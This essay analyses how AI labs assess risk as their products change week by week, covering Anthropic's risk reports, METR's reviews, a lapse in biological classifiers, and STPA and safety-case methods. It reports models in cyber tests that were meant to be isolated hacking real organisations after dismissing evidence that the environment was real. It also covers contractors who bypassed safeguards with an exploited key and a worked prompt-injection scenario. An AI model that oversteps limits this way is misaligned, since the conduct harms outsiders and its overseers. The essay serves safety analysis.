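OpenAI also faced complaints in April 2025 that it was testing its models too quickly. The Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to assess some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

OpenAI gave a similar reason in its framework that month, writing that it could now release better models more often and so needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests still worked. This approach is sensible for known risks, but the GPT-4o update passed its automated tests less than two weeks later, and only people who spent time with the model noticed something was wrong.

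Competition added to the pressure. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic had taken a stricter position in 2023, when it excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for measuring risk, specifically to avoid a "race to the bottom".

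Another dispute concerned system cards and model cards, the documents in which companies report their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's reply was consistent with its written commitments. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, and its framework required public disclosure only for "major deployments". But OpenAI decided which releases were frontier models or major deployments. An outsider who disagreed with a decision could not examine the test results, because OpenAI had withheld them on the basis of that decision.

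Google may have finished its tests before the release and needed three more weeks to write them up, so the late model card doesn't prove that the analysis lagged behind the product. A company could settle the question by publishing the date it finished each test and the exact version it tested.

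## AI labs in 2026: periodic risk reports and what changed between them

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed re-evaluation triggers with a commitment to publish *risk reports*, periodic assessments of the risks of the models it has in use. Under the old rules, the company checked whether each new model had improved enough to need full testing. For a risk report, it picks a date and assesses all its models as of that date, along with their safeguards.

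Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly hard to be confident that a model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The risk reports extend this kind of argument to Anthropic's other models. They also go further than the system card for each release, which mainly assesses what a model can do.

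### What Anthropic has to publish, and when

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains these rules on timing:

- Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a *coverage date*, at most 30 days before publication.
- The report covers every model that is publicly available on that date.
- It also covers an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models in an earlier report. This includes any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.
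- When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks without waiting for the next report.
- For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, which may be some time after staff start using it. As with SafeScrum's "simple" changes, someone has to suspect a problem before the closer analysis begins.

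Most weekly changes will not meet either condition for a separate analysis, so they are left to the next report. If reports come out every six months and changes arrive evenly, the next coverage date is on average 13 weeks after a change, and publication takes another four. At five safety-relevant changes a week, Little's law implies that, at any time, about 86 changes in use are not covered by any published report. With a report every three months, the number falls to about 54. Anthropic may have analysed many of these changes internally, but outsiders cannot tell which.

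Each report must also discuss noteworthy changes to the company's safeguards since the last report, and whether the company's decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. This should eventually correct the record, but only after the changes have been in use for months.

Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that authors would not have to add last-minute developments. It chose 15 July for the report it published on 14 August, using the full 30 days allowed. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the delay, "Now it seems like quite a while, huh?" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Claude Opus 5, for example, was released after the coverage date. With a fixed date, readers at least know which version of the company the report describes, which QUMAS achieved with its hardening sprints.

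Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, decide whether the public version leaves out that much. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

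A model can cross the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration, where Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together used to multiply effective compute by nine each year, at the doubled rate they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

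Anthropic has changed the policy nearly as often as its models, issuing five versions in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July. It revised the definition of this threshold in two of them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie new assessments to changes in a model or product and set no regular interval. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the releases and updates described earlier, as well as agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical".

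Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Under the framework, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. These assessments continue until the company retires the model or releases a more capable one. If a model reaches one of the critical levels for machine-learning research, the company also reviews a safety case before using it internally at large scale. It publishes results in each model's card. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both machine-learning research levels as not reached.

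On the day of a major release, these rules can produce a more current analysis than Anthropic's. They are weaker for a series of small updates, none of which seems important enough to assess. A document about one model also has no obvious place for faults in the company's wider operation, such as a safeguard that was never switched on for some users.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which all three companies have signed, combines the two approaches. Under its safety and security chapter, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and changes in how people use the model. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the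 new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

The Code comes closer than the labs' own rules to having a trigger that covers the memory feature described earlier, because it includes changes in a model's tools and use. But the feature would have to affect a risk on the scale that the Code covers, and bad medical advice to individual users might not qualify.

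California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they have given the office in writing. This default interval is shorter than the one Anthropic's policy sets for risks inside the company, but the summaries are not made public. Large developers must also review their published framework at least once a year and explain any material change to it within 30 days. Anthropic handles its duties under the law in separate documents.

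### Anthropic's releases, reports and reviews

Anthropic's new policy took effect on February 24, and the company published its first risk report between then and the end of the month.

On 12 March, METR (2026) reviewed the earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and had announced Fable 5 by 10 June. Days later, it shut down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under a government order that cited a risk of users bypassing their safeguards. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the risk minimal.

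| Date in 2026 | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | – |
| 24–28 February | First risk report | – |
| 12 March | METR reviews the sabotage report | 30 days after the report |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview in use | 15 to 19 weeks before the next risk report |
| May | METR reviews the research section of the first risk report | 9 to 14 weeks after the report |
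| 28 May | Opus 4.8 released | 78 days before the next risk report |
| By 10 June | Fable 5 announced | At least 65 days before the next risk report |
| 15 July | Coverage date of the second risk report | – |
| 14 August | Second risk report | About 24 weeks after the first |
| 20 October | METR reviews its misalignment section | 67 days after the report, 97 after the coverage date |
| 5 November | METR reviews its research section | 83 days after the report, 113 after the coverage date |

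Anthropic met its six-month limit with about two weeks to spare. The gaps between a release and the next report show how long readers waited for an assessment of the company as a whole. System cards and separate analyses can cover a new model sooner, on the day it comes out.

The outside reviews took longer to appear. When the policy requires an outside review, Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. None of these reviews was required, and only the first appeared within that time.

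METR's May review covered only the risk that "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" could automate research. Its conclusion did not apply to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was already in use by April.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was still useful because it exposed weak evidence. Anthropic's argument in February had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answered "no", up to 17 per cent of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95 per cent confidence.

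METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. That absence is only informative after people have used a model for some time, so it could not have supported the decision to release Opus 4.6.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

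Anthropic runs *classifiers*, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. It first released models with them in May 2025. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with fairly basic skills. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

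The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Staff who checked the usual records would have seen nothing unusual, because the records left out this traffic.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

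That is reassuring if Sonnet 5 rarely misses a dangerous conversation. Anthropic could check this by mixing known harmful conversations into the data and counting how many the model caught. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would not be enough, because the misuse Anthropic is worried about is so rare. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, up to one in 1,000 could still be harmful, or 133,000 out of 133 million.

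Anthropic already knew about the hazard, but its analysis was wrong because it relied on a control that did not work on one route to the models. Anthropic wrote in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In STPA terms, the platforms were missing from the control structure. The analysis was wrong from the day the safeguards went into use, so a re-evaluation trigger based on changes to the model would not have helped. The classifiers were missing from the platforms for 11 months, and a published risk analysis first covered the gap about 15 months after the classifiers were introduced.

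The Next Web does not explain what first drew attention to the missing classifiers. Also in April, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all the delay came from not knowing about it.

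Comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers checked could have revealed the larger gap much sooner. The platforms produced about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, so the difference would have been obvious. Sending a harmless test message through every route each day and checking that the classifiers blocked it would also have worked, including on routes with no logs.

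After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the biological risk in February from very low to low. It also wrote that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. This seems right, and it applies to any company that has tested its safeguards only on the routes it remembered to list.

The same report shows how changing a threshold can affect the result. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people making them. Since May, it has covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant uplift to people making such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but readers comparing the February and August reports need to know that the definition changed,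 because the models might have met the old one.

### How much faster research was going

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

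The difference matters because the policy's figure is two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

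| Measure | Increase over the earlier rate of progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

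METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The ranges were too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below the threshold of two. A policy that ties duties to an exact number therefore needs a rule for estimates close to it. The cautious rule would be to treat the threshold as crossed once the plausible range includes two.

Anthropic had listed this hazard and was measuring it, but part of the problem was that the quantity it measured was changing quickly. If progress has doubled in speed, six months now bring as much change as a year used to, so reports on a constant schedule give readers an increasingly outdated picture. METR's estimate is also for October, while the report describes July, and the true figure may have risen in between.

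That cannot explain the difference between the public and private versions, which Anthropic wrote at the same time. The difference became known because an outside reviewer had seen both. Publishing the estimate with its range would have prevented the problem in August. A review before publication might also have prevented it, and the policy says Anthropic will try to work towards such reviews.

Readers still cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did not want its confidential information to speed up its competitors' work. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help others do so. However, it also means that the evidence is hardest to publish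 when the risk is growing fastest. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

### Simulations that were connected to the internet

To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers give it a practice network and tell it everything there is simulated. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during such tests (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

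On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a separate case in which agents using Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, described the case in a letter to Anthropic.

The models had some evidence that their environment was real. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. In a September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour in the four incidents to be misaligned because the models had discounted such evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

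The testers and the models both wrongly assumed that the network was isolated. A harmful action in an isolated network causes no loss, so the testers could reasonably run models there with weaker safeguards. Once the network was connected, the same model doing the same task could harm outsiders. The 737 MAX had a similar problem when its pilots had never flown the previous 737. In both cases, the product matched its analysis, but the conditions around it did not. Unlike in the MAX case, the hazard here was created by the tests meant to find hazards.

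The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a later letter from Rep. Casar's office. In the letter, the office complained that it found nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

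That is probably fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time. But the evidence was in its transcripts, and the company disclosed the first three incidents a week after it started looking. If it had reviewed the transcripts every week, it might have found the April incident within days. Checking before each test that the environment could not reach the internet would have been even better, because it would have tested that assumption before anyone relied on it.

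Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several changes the company made in response. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Because the incidents had happened in environments run by other organisations, it also asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

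In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty. The July disclosure came after the report's coverage date, but the company considered it important enough to include.

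### What the periodic reports have revealed

The strongest argument for periodic reports is that Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap in one. A system card for a new model probably would not have mentioned a contractor platform that had been running since the previous year. The August report also corrected the February rating and described "Model 2", which was slightly more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so it might never have had a system card. The Next Web notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for them.

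The misalignment section also divides its argument into eight main claims that readers can examine separately. These include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. The argument is close to a safety case. Anthropic could tell readers which claims each later change affects, although the report comes out too rarely for weekly updates.

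Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of that section misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes. The model called the section largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment.

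Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and wrote that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile given more time. The section concerned the safety of models like the one reviewing it, and a model is a poor judge of that. But comparing a draft with thousands of internal documents is useful, and a company could repeat a 24-minute review every week.

Independent reviewers have had less freedom. According to a Reuters investigation summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) acknowledge in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October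 review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. For the November reviews, METR had much more access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something.

METR has also tried using one reporting period for several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, covering 16 February to 16 March. Readers could therefore compare the companies without having to allow for different assessment dates.

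When the August report appeared, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of it, and Mowshowitz recommended that the Trust request one next time. Anthropic's next report is due by 14 February 2027. If METR takes as long to review it as it took to review the research section, its review will appear in early May, nearly four months after the earliest coverage date the policy allows.

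## How hazard analysis could run in an AI lab's weekly cycle

Several researchers have proposed methods that an AI lab could apply to each change, without waiting for the next periodic risk report. Most adapt STPA or the safety case, and hardly any have been tried on a working product.

### Mylius's case for STPA

According to Mylius, the frameworks AI companies publish mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to find hazards, but describe no systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, a company cannot be very sure it has found every important hazard, and that a safety case built on an incomplete list will have the same gaps.

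The control structure is the most useful part of the proposal for a lab that changes its product every week. It would cover monitoring programs, reviewers and teams as well as the models. An analyst could use it to look up which commands a change affects, without searching through documents or relying on a colleague's memory.

Mylius would build the safety case from the same material. The claim that the system is safe rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims about hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and finally on evidence that the safeguards work. If a change creates a new loss scenario, the analyst can follow the chain upwards to find which claims need revising. The trace links in Dronology work on the same principle, but here the links come from the STPA.

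To spread the work, Mylius suggests that companies share common parts of an analysis through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Carmakers already do something similar with AUTOSAR, a set of standard interfaces for the electronics in cars. Sharing would save the most work on parts every lab has, such as human review of suspicious outputs. It would help less with faults specific to one company, like the software flag that turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers.

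In the proposed pilot, one or two people would choose a single threat and interview the staff who know the system. After the STPA, they would compare its hazards with those the company had already found and record the hours the work took. Someone with a background in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A lab should also have the same people update the analysis after a month of changes and record those hours separately, because whether a weekly process is practical depends mostly on how long updates take.

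Mylius has applied the method only to a published sketch of a safety case and recommends trying it on a real system, with information from the system's developers.

### Trials on real and reconstructed systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to real systems: a sepsis warning system for premature babies in the Netherlands, an insulin-dosing algorithm in Canada, and demonstration platforms that artists use to turn text into images. Both medical systems were still in development.

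The four steps of STPA carried over with some changes, which the researchers collected in a guideline called PHASE. An analyst using PHASE draws the system boundary around the process of building and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. The analyst also allows for components that change roles. For example, the sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. The hospital could make that change by memo, so a search of the code would not reveal it.

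Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the safeguards. They list monitoring such hazards over time as a benefit of the method, but they infer this from how the control diagrams work and did not repeat an analysis after a system had changed.

The analyses also took time. For the insulin algorithm, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The work on image platforms involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The researchers checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, and tried the guideline with students on a graduate course, but did not compare it with another method.

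In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied the use of an AI coding agent inside a lab. They had no internal data from any company, so they reconstructed a generic lab from public documents and analysed it with STPA and two related methods. They checked the documents for incomplete control loops and found about 50 points where the published rules were incomplete or inconsistent.

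Two of their findings matter for a weekly process. Code reviewers examined changes one at a time, and the documents named nobody who would notice if many small changes to access rules added up to a much looser policy. The documents also named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could cut it back. A lab may well have filled these gaps without saying so publicly.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same sources. A lab should therefore keep one approved diagram and edit it. If a new analyst redrew it each week, nobody could tell which differences came from changes to the product.

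### Safety cases that follow the product

A manager approving a release also needs to know whether the safety argument still holds. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) adapted dynamic safety cases to AI models using methods from automated driving. A developer writes the argument in a form that software can partly check and ties its claims to live measurements called *safety performance indicators*. The researchers demonstrated this on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills, not on a safety case in use at a lab.

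*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern for products that keep changing. The developer argues that each new version is at least as safe as the one before, and supports this with dated evidence that can be traced to earlier versions. In a weekly cycle, however, increases in risk too small for the tests to detect can add up. If the tests cannot detect a relative increase of 1 per cent in how often a model does something harmful, 52 versions in a row could pass while the rate rose by 68 per cent (1.01 to the power of 52 is 1.68). The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference from, say, a year earlier.

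Google DeepMind has written a safety case arguing that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that such a case state which events require a reassessment, and the model version, uses and capability levels beyond which it no longer applies. The reviewers write that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without upkeep.

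SafeScrum's developers have also written about AI. In *The AI Act and The Agile Safety Plan*, Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn (2025) apply their safety plan to systems that count as high-risk under EU law, mainly in the process industry, cars, railways and shipping. Their chapter *Compliance with Regulations, AI, and Functional Safety Standards* (2025) matches articles of the AI Act to existing standards. They find only three documents that combine functional safety with AI, and judge the current standards insufficient. The chapter reports no trial, and its advice on agile adaptation mostly concerns keeping up with new regulations and standards, which arrive much less often than weekly releases.

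### An assistant that can send email

No published trial follows an AI product through a week of changes, so the lab and the figures below are invented.

The lab's assistant can read a user's inbox, draft replies and remember facts from earlier conversations. Until now, the user has pressed "send", but the lab wants the assistant to send messages itself.

On Monday, an engineer records the change and the reason for it, along with the exact versions of the model, system prompt and email software. An analyst then puts it into one of three classes:

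| Class | When it applies | Changes this week |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The change affects no recorded hazard or safeguard and adds no command, data source, group of users or route to the model | 32 |
| Review | The change alters something that an entry in the hazard log relies on; the lab may release it and must analyse it soon afterwards | 6 |
| Hold | The change adds a command, a route to the model or new model weights (the numbers a model learns in training); the lab analyses it before release | 2 |

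Sending email is a new command, so the lab holds the change. Like the memory feature described earlier, the change would not trigger a rule based on computing power. EU guidelines on modifying general-purpose models include a computing threshold, but it is only indicative. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the overriding test is whether the modification could substantially change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

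On Tuesday, the analyst spends an hour with the engineers updating the control structure. They add one arrow, from the assistant to the mail server, labelled "send". An older arrow, from the inbox to the assistant, now matters more. Strangers can write to that inbox, and their messages might contain instructions that the assistant obeys, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Before the assistant could send mail, such an attack could at worst produce a strange draft.

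The hazard log already lists the possibility that private information can reach someone the user has not approved (H-1). The main safeguard was that users read each draft before sending it, and the new feature removes that step. The analyst adds two hazards: a message the user did not intend can go out in the user's name (H-2), and the user can wrongly believe a message was sent (H-3).

The analyst then asks STPA's four questions about the "send" command, which takes three hours:

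| Question | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | The assistant does not send a message that the user thinks has gone (H-3) | The mail server rejects the message, but the assistant reports success |
| What if the assistant gives it when it should not? | The assistant sends private information to someone the user has not approved (H-1) | The assistant obeys instructions in an incoming email |
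| What if it is mistimed? | The assistant sends a message after the user has cancelled it (H-2) | The cancellation arrives too late |
| What if it lasts too long? | The assistant keeps sending messages after finishing the task (H-2) | The permission never expires, and the assistant gets into an endless exchange with another company's assistant |

Sending one message takes only a moment, so the last question is really about how long the permission lasts.

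Working out the loss scenarios takes another four hours because the analyst also has to consider older features. For example, the assistant's memory could lead it to mention a user's illness in an email to her employer, even without an attacker.

On Wednesday, the team adds an ordinary program, separate from the model, that requires the user to approve any recipient they have not written to before. It also delays each message by 30 seconds so the user can cancel it. The permission expires when the task ends, and the assistant reports a message as sent only after the server accepts it.

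The analyst spends three hours writing tests for these safeguards and for prompt injection. Suppose the team sends the assistant 300 emails with hidden instructions and it follows none of the instructions. The team can then be 95 per cent confident that such attacks succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But if attackers send 10,000 similar emails a week, up to 100 could still succeed, and real attackers will also try things the testers did not. The approval program is valuable because it still works when someone has fooled the model.

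### Release, monitoring and the first incident

On Thursday, a named manager decides whether to release the feature. The lab also names someone who can withdraw it without asking permission, which addresses one of the gaps Carlucci and colleagues found. Withdrawal stops further messages but cannot recall those already sent, so the lab starts with 2,000 of its 200,000 users.

If each user sends five messages a day through the assistant, the first group sends 30,000 in three days. If none of those messages is harmful, the lab can be 95 per cent confident that the harmful rate is below about one in 10,000. All 200,000 users would send a million messages a day, so there could still be about 100 harmful ones daily. The trial release can catch common faults, but the lab has to rely on its safeguards for rare ones.

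Monitoring should include the two checks suggested earlier for Anthropic's classifiers. The lab compares the number of messages the mail server sent with the number the approval program handled, and each day it tries to send a harmless message to an unapproved address through every route.

On Friday, a user complains that the assistant replied to everyone in a conversation and quoted her salary. She had written to all of them before, so the program did not ask her to approve the reply. The analyst records the incident in the hazard log and adds a loss scenario to the existing row on private information. The team writes a test that reproduces the fault and adds a fix to its backlog. The fix alters a safeguard, so it goes through the same process the following week as a "review" change.

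### Does the team keep up?

Suppose the lab has two analysts, each with 30 hours a week for this work. The email feature took 11 hours, and the other held change takes the same:

| Work | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Classifying 40 changes, at six minutes each | 4 |
| Rechecking four of the routine changes, at half an hour each | 2 |
| Analysing six "review" changes, at three hours each | 18 |
| Analysing two "hold" changes, at 11 hours each | 22 |
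| Reading incident reports and monitoring results | 4 |
| Total | 50 of 60 |

The eight changes that need analysis each week take five hours each on average, or 40 hours in total. The analysts have 50 hours a week for this work, enough for ten changes, so they can keep up. By the queueing model used earlier, waiting and analysis together take about half a week per change. That time is analysis lag for "review" changes and a release delay for "hold" changes.

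The team has little spare capacity. If one analyst is away for a week, the other can finish only four analyses, and the team needs the next two weeks to clear the four left over. If the lab makes 50 changes a week instead of 40, the same mix of work takes about 61 hours and the backlog keeps growing.

Average lag can also hide a problem. If three changes have waited for a day and one difficult change has waited for 60 days, the average is about 16 days, which describes none of them. A lab could track several measures of freshness:

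| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Age of the oldest change in use that nobody has analysed | A difficult analysis that everyone keeps postponing |
| Number of changes in use that nobody has analysed | A growing backlog |
| Share of "routine" changes that a second person reclassifies | Safety-relevant changes that skip analysis |
| Time since someone last checked each assumption about users and surroundings | Changes outside the product |
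| Time from the start of a hazardous condition to its entry in the hazard log | Changes and faults that nobody recorded |

The first two measures count only changes that someone has recognised as relevant, so the third checks for relevant changes that were classed as routine. Suppose the second person rechecks 40 routine changes over ten weeks and reclassifies two, or 5 per cent, as relevant. At that rate, about 1.6 of the 32 routine changes each week should have had an analysis, and the team would be missing one relevant change in six. A sample of 40 is small, though, and the true error rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

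In the case of Anthropic's missing classifiers, the first two measures would have been perfect because there was no recorded change to analyse. The last measure would have been about 11 months.

The lab could act on these numbers by pausing releases of "review" changes whenever the oldest unanalysed one is more than two weeks old. This would give engineers a reason to help the analysts finish.

### When retraining changes everything

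The email feature was easy to trace because it added one command. The lab's other held change that week might be a new set of model weights, which would take much longer than 11 hours to analyze. Retraining can alter how the assistant writes, whom it trusts and when it refuses, including in areas the developers did not mean to change, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains why older kinds of hazard analysis are difficult to apply to learning systems. Those methods have worked well for systems that mostly behave predictably and do not develop new abilities. The paper offers prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes with STPA. Barrett and colleagues have not yet covered systems that modify their own training, a gap that will matter more as AI does more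 of the labs' research.

Trace links help little when the model's weights change. Suppose the lab's hazard analysis has 400 rows, and 300 depend on the model's behaviour. Following the links from the new weights would flag all 300. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 25 hours, and the analyst could not tell from a row's wording how the new model behaves.

The list of unsafe control actions remains valid after the model is retrained. For example, sending private information to a stranger is unsafe whichever weights the assistant uses. Retraining may create new causes of these actions, but it mainly undermines the evidence that they will be rare, so the lab has to renew that evidence.

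The lab could treat the model as a component with stated assumptions, much as the safety contracts proposed for cars do with car components. One assumption might be that the model obeys hidden instructions in fewer than 1 per cent of test emails. Every row of the hazard analysis that relies on this assumption would link to it, and the analyst would reopen those rows only if the new weights failed the test. This is probably the most efficient approach, but it covers only the assumptions that someone has written down. For example, a list based on OpenAI's tests at the time would not have flagged the GPT-4o update.

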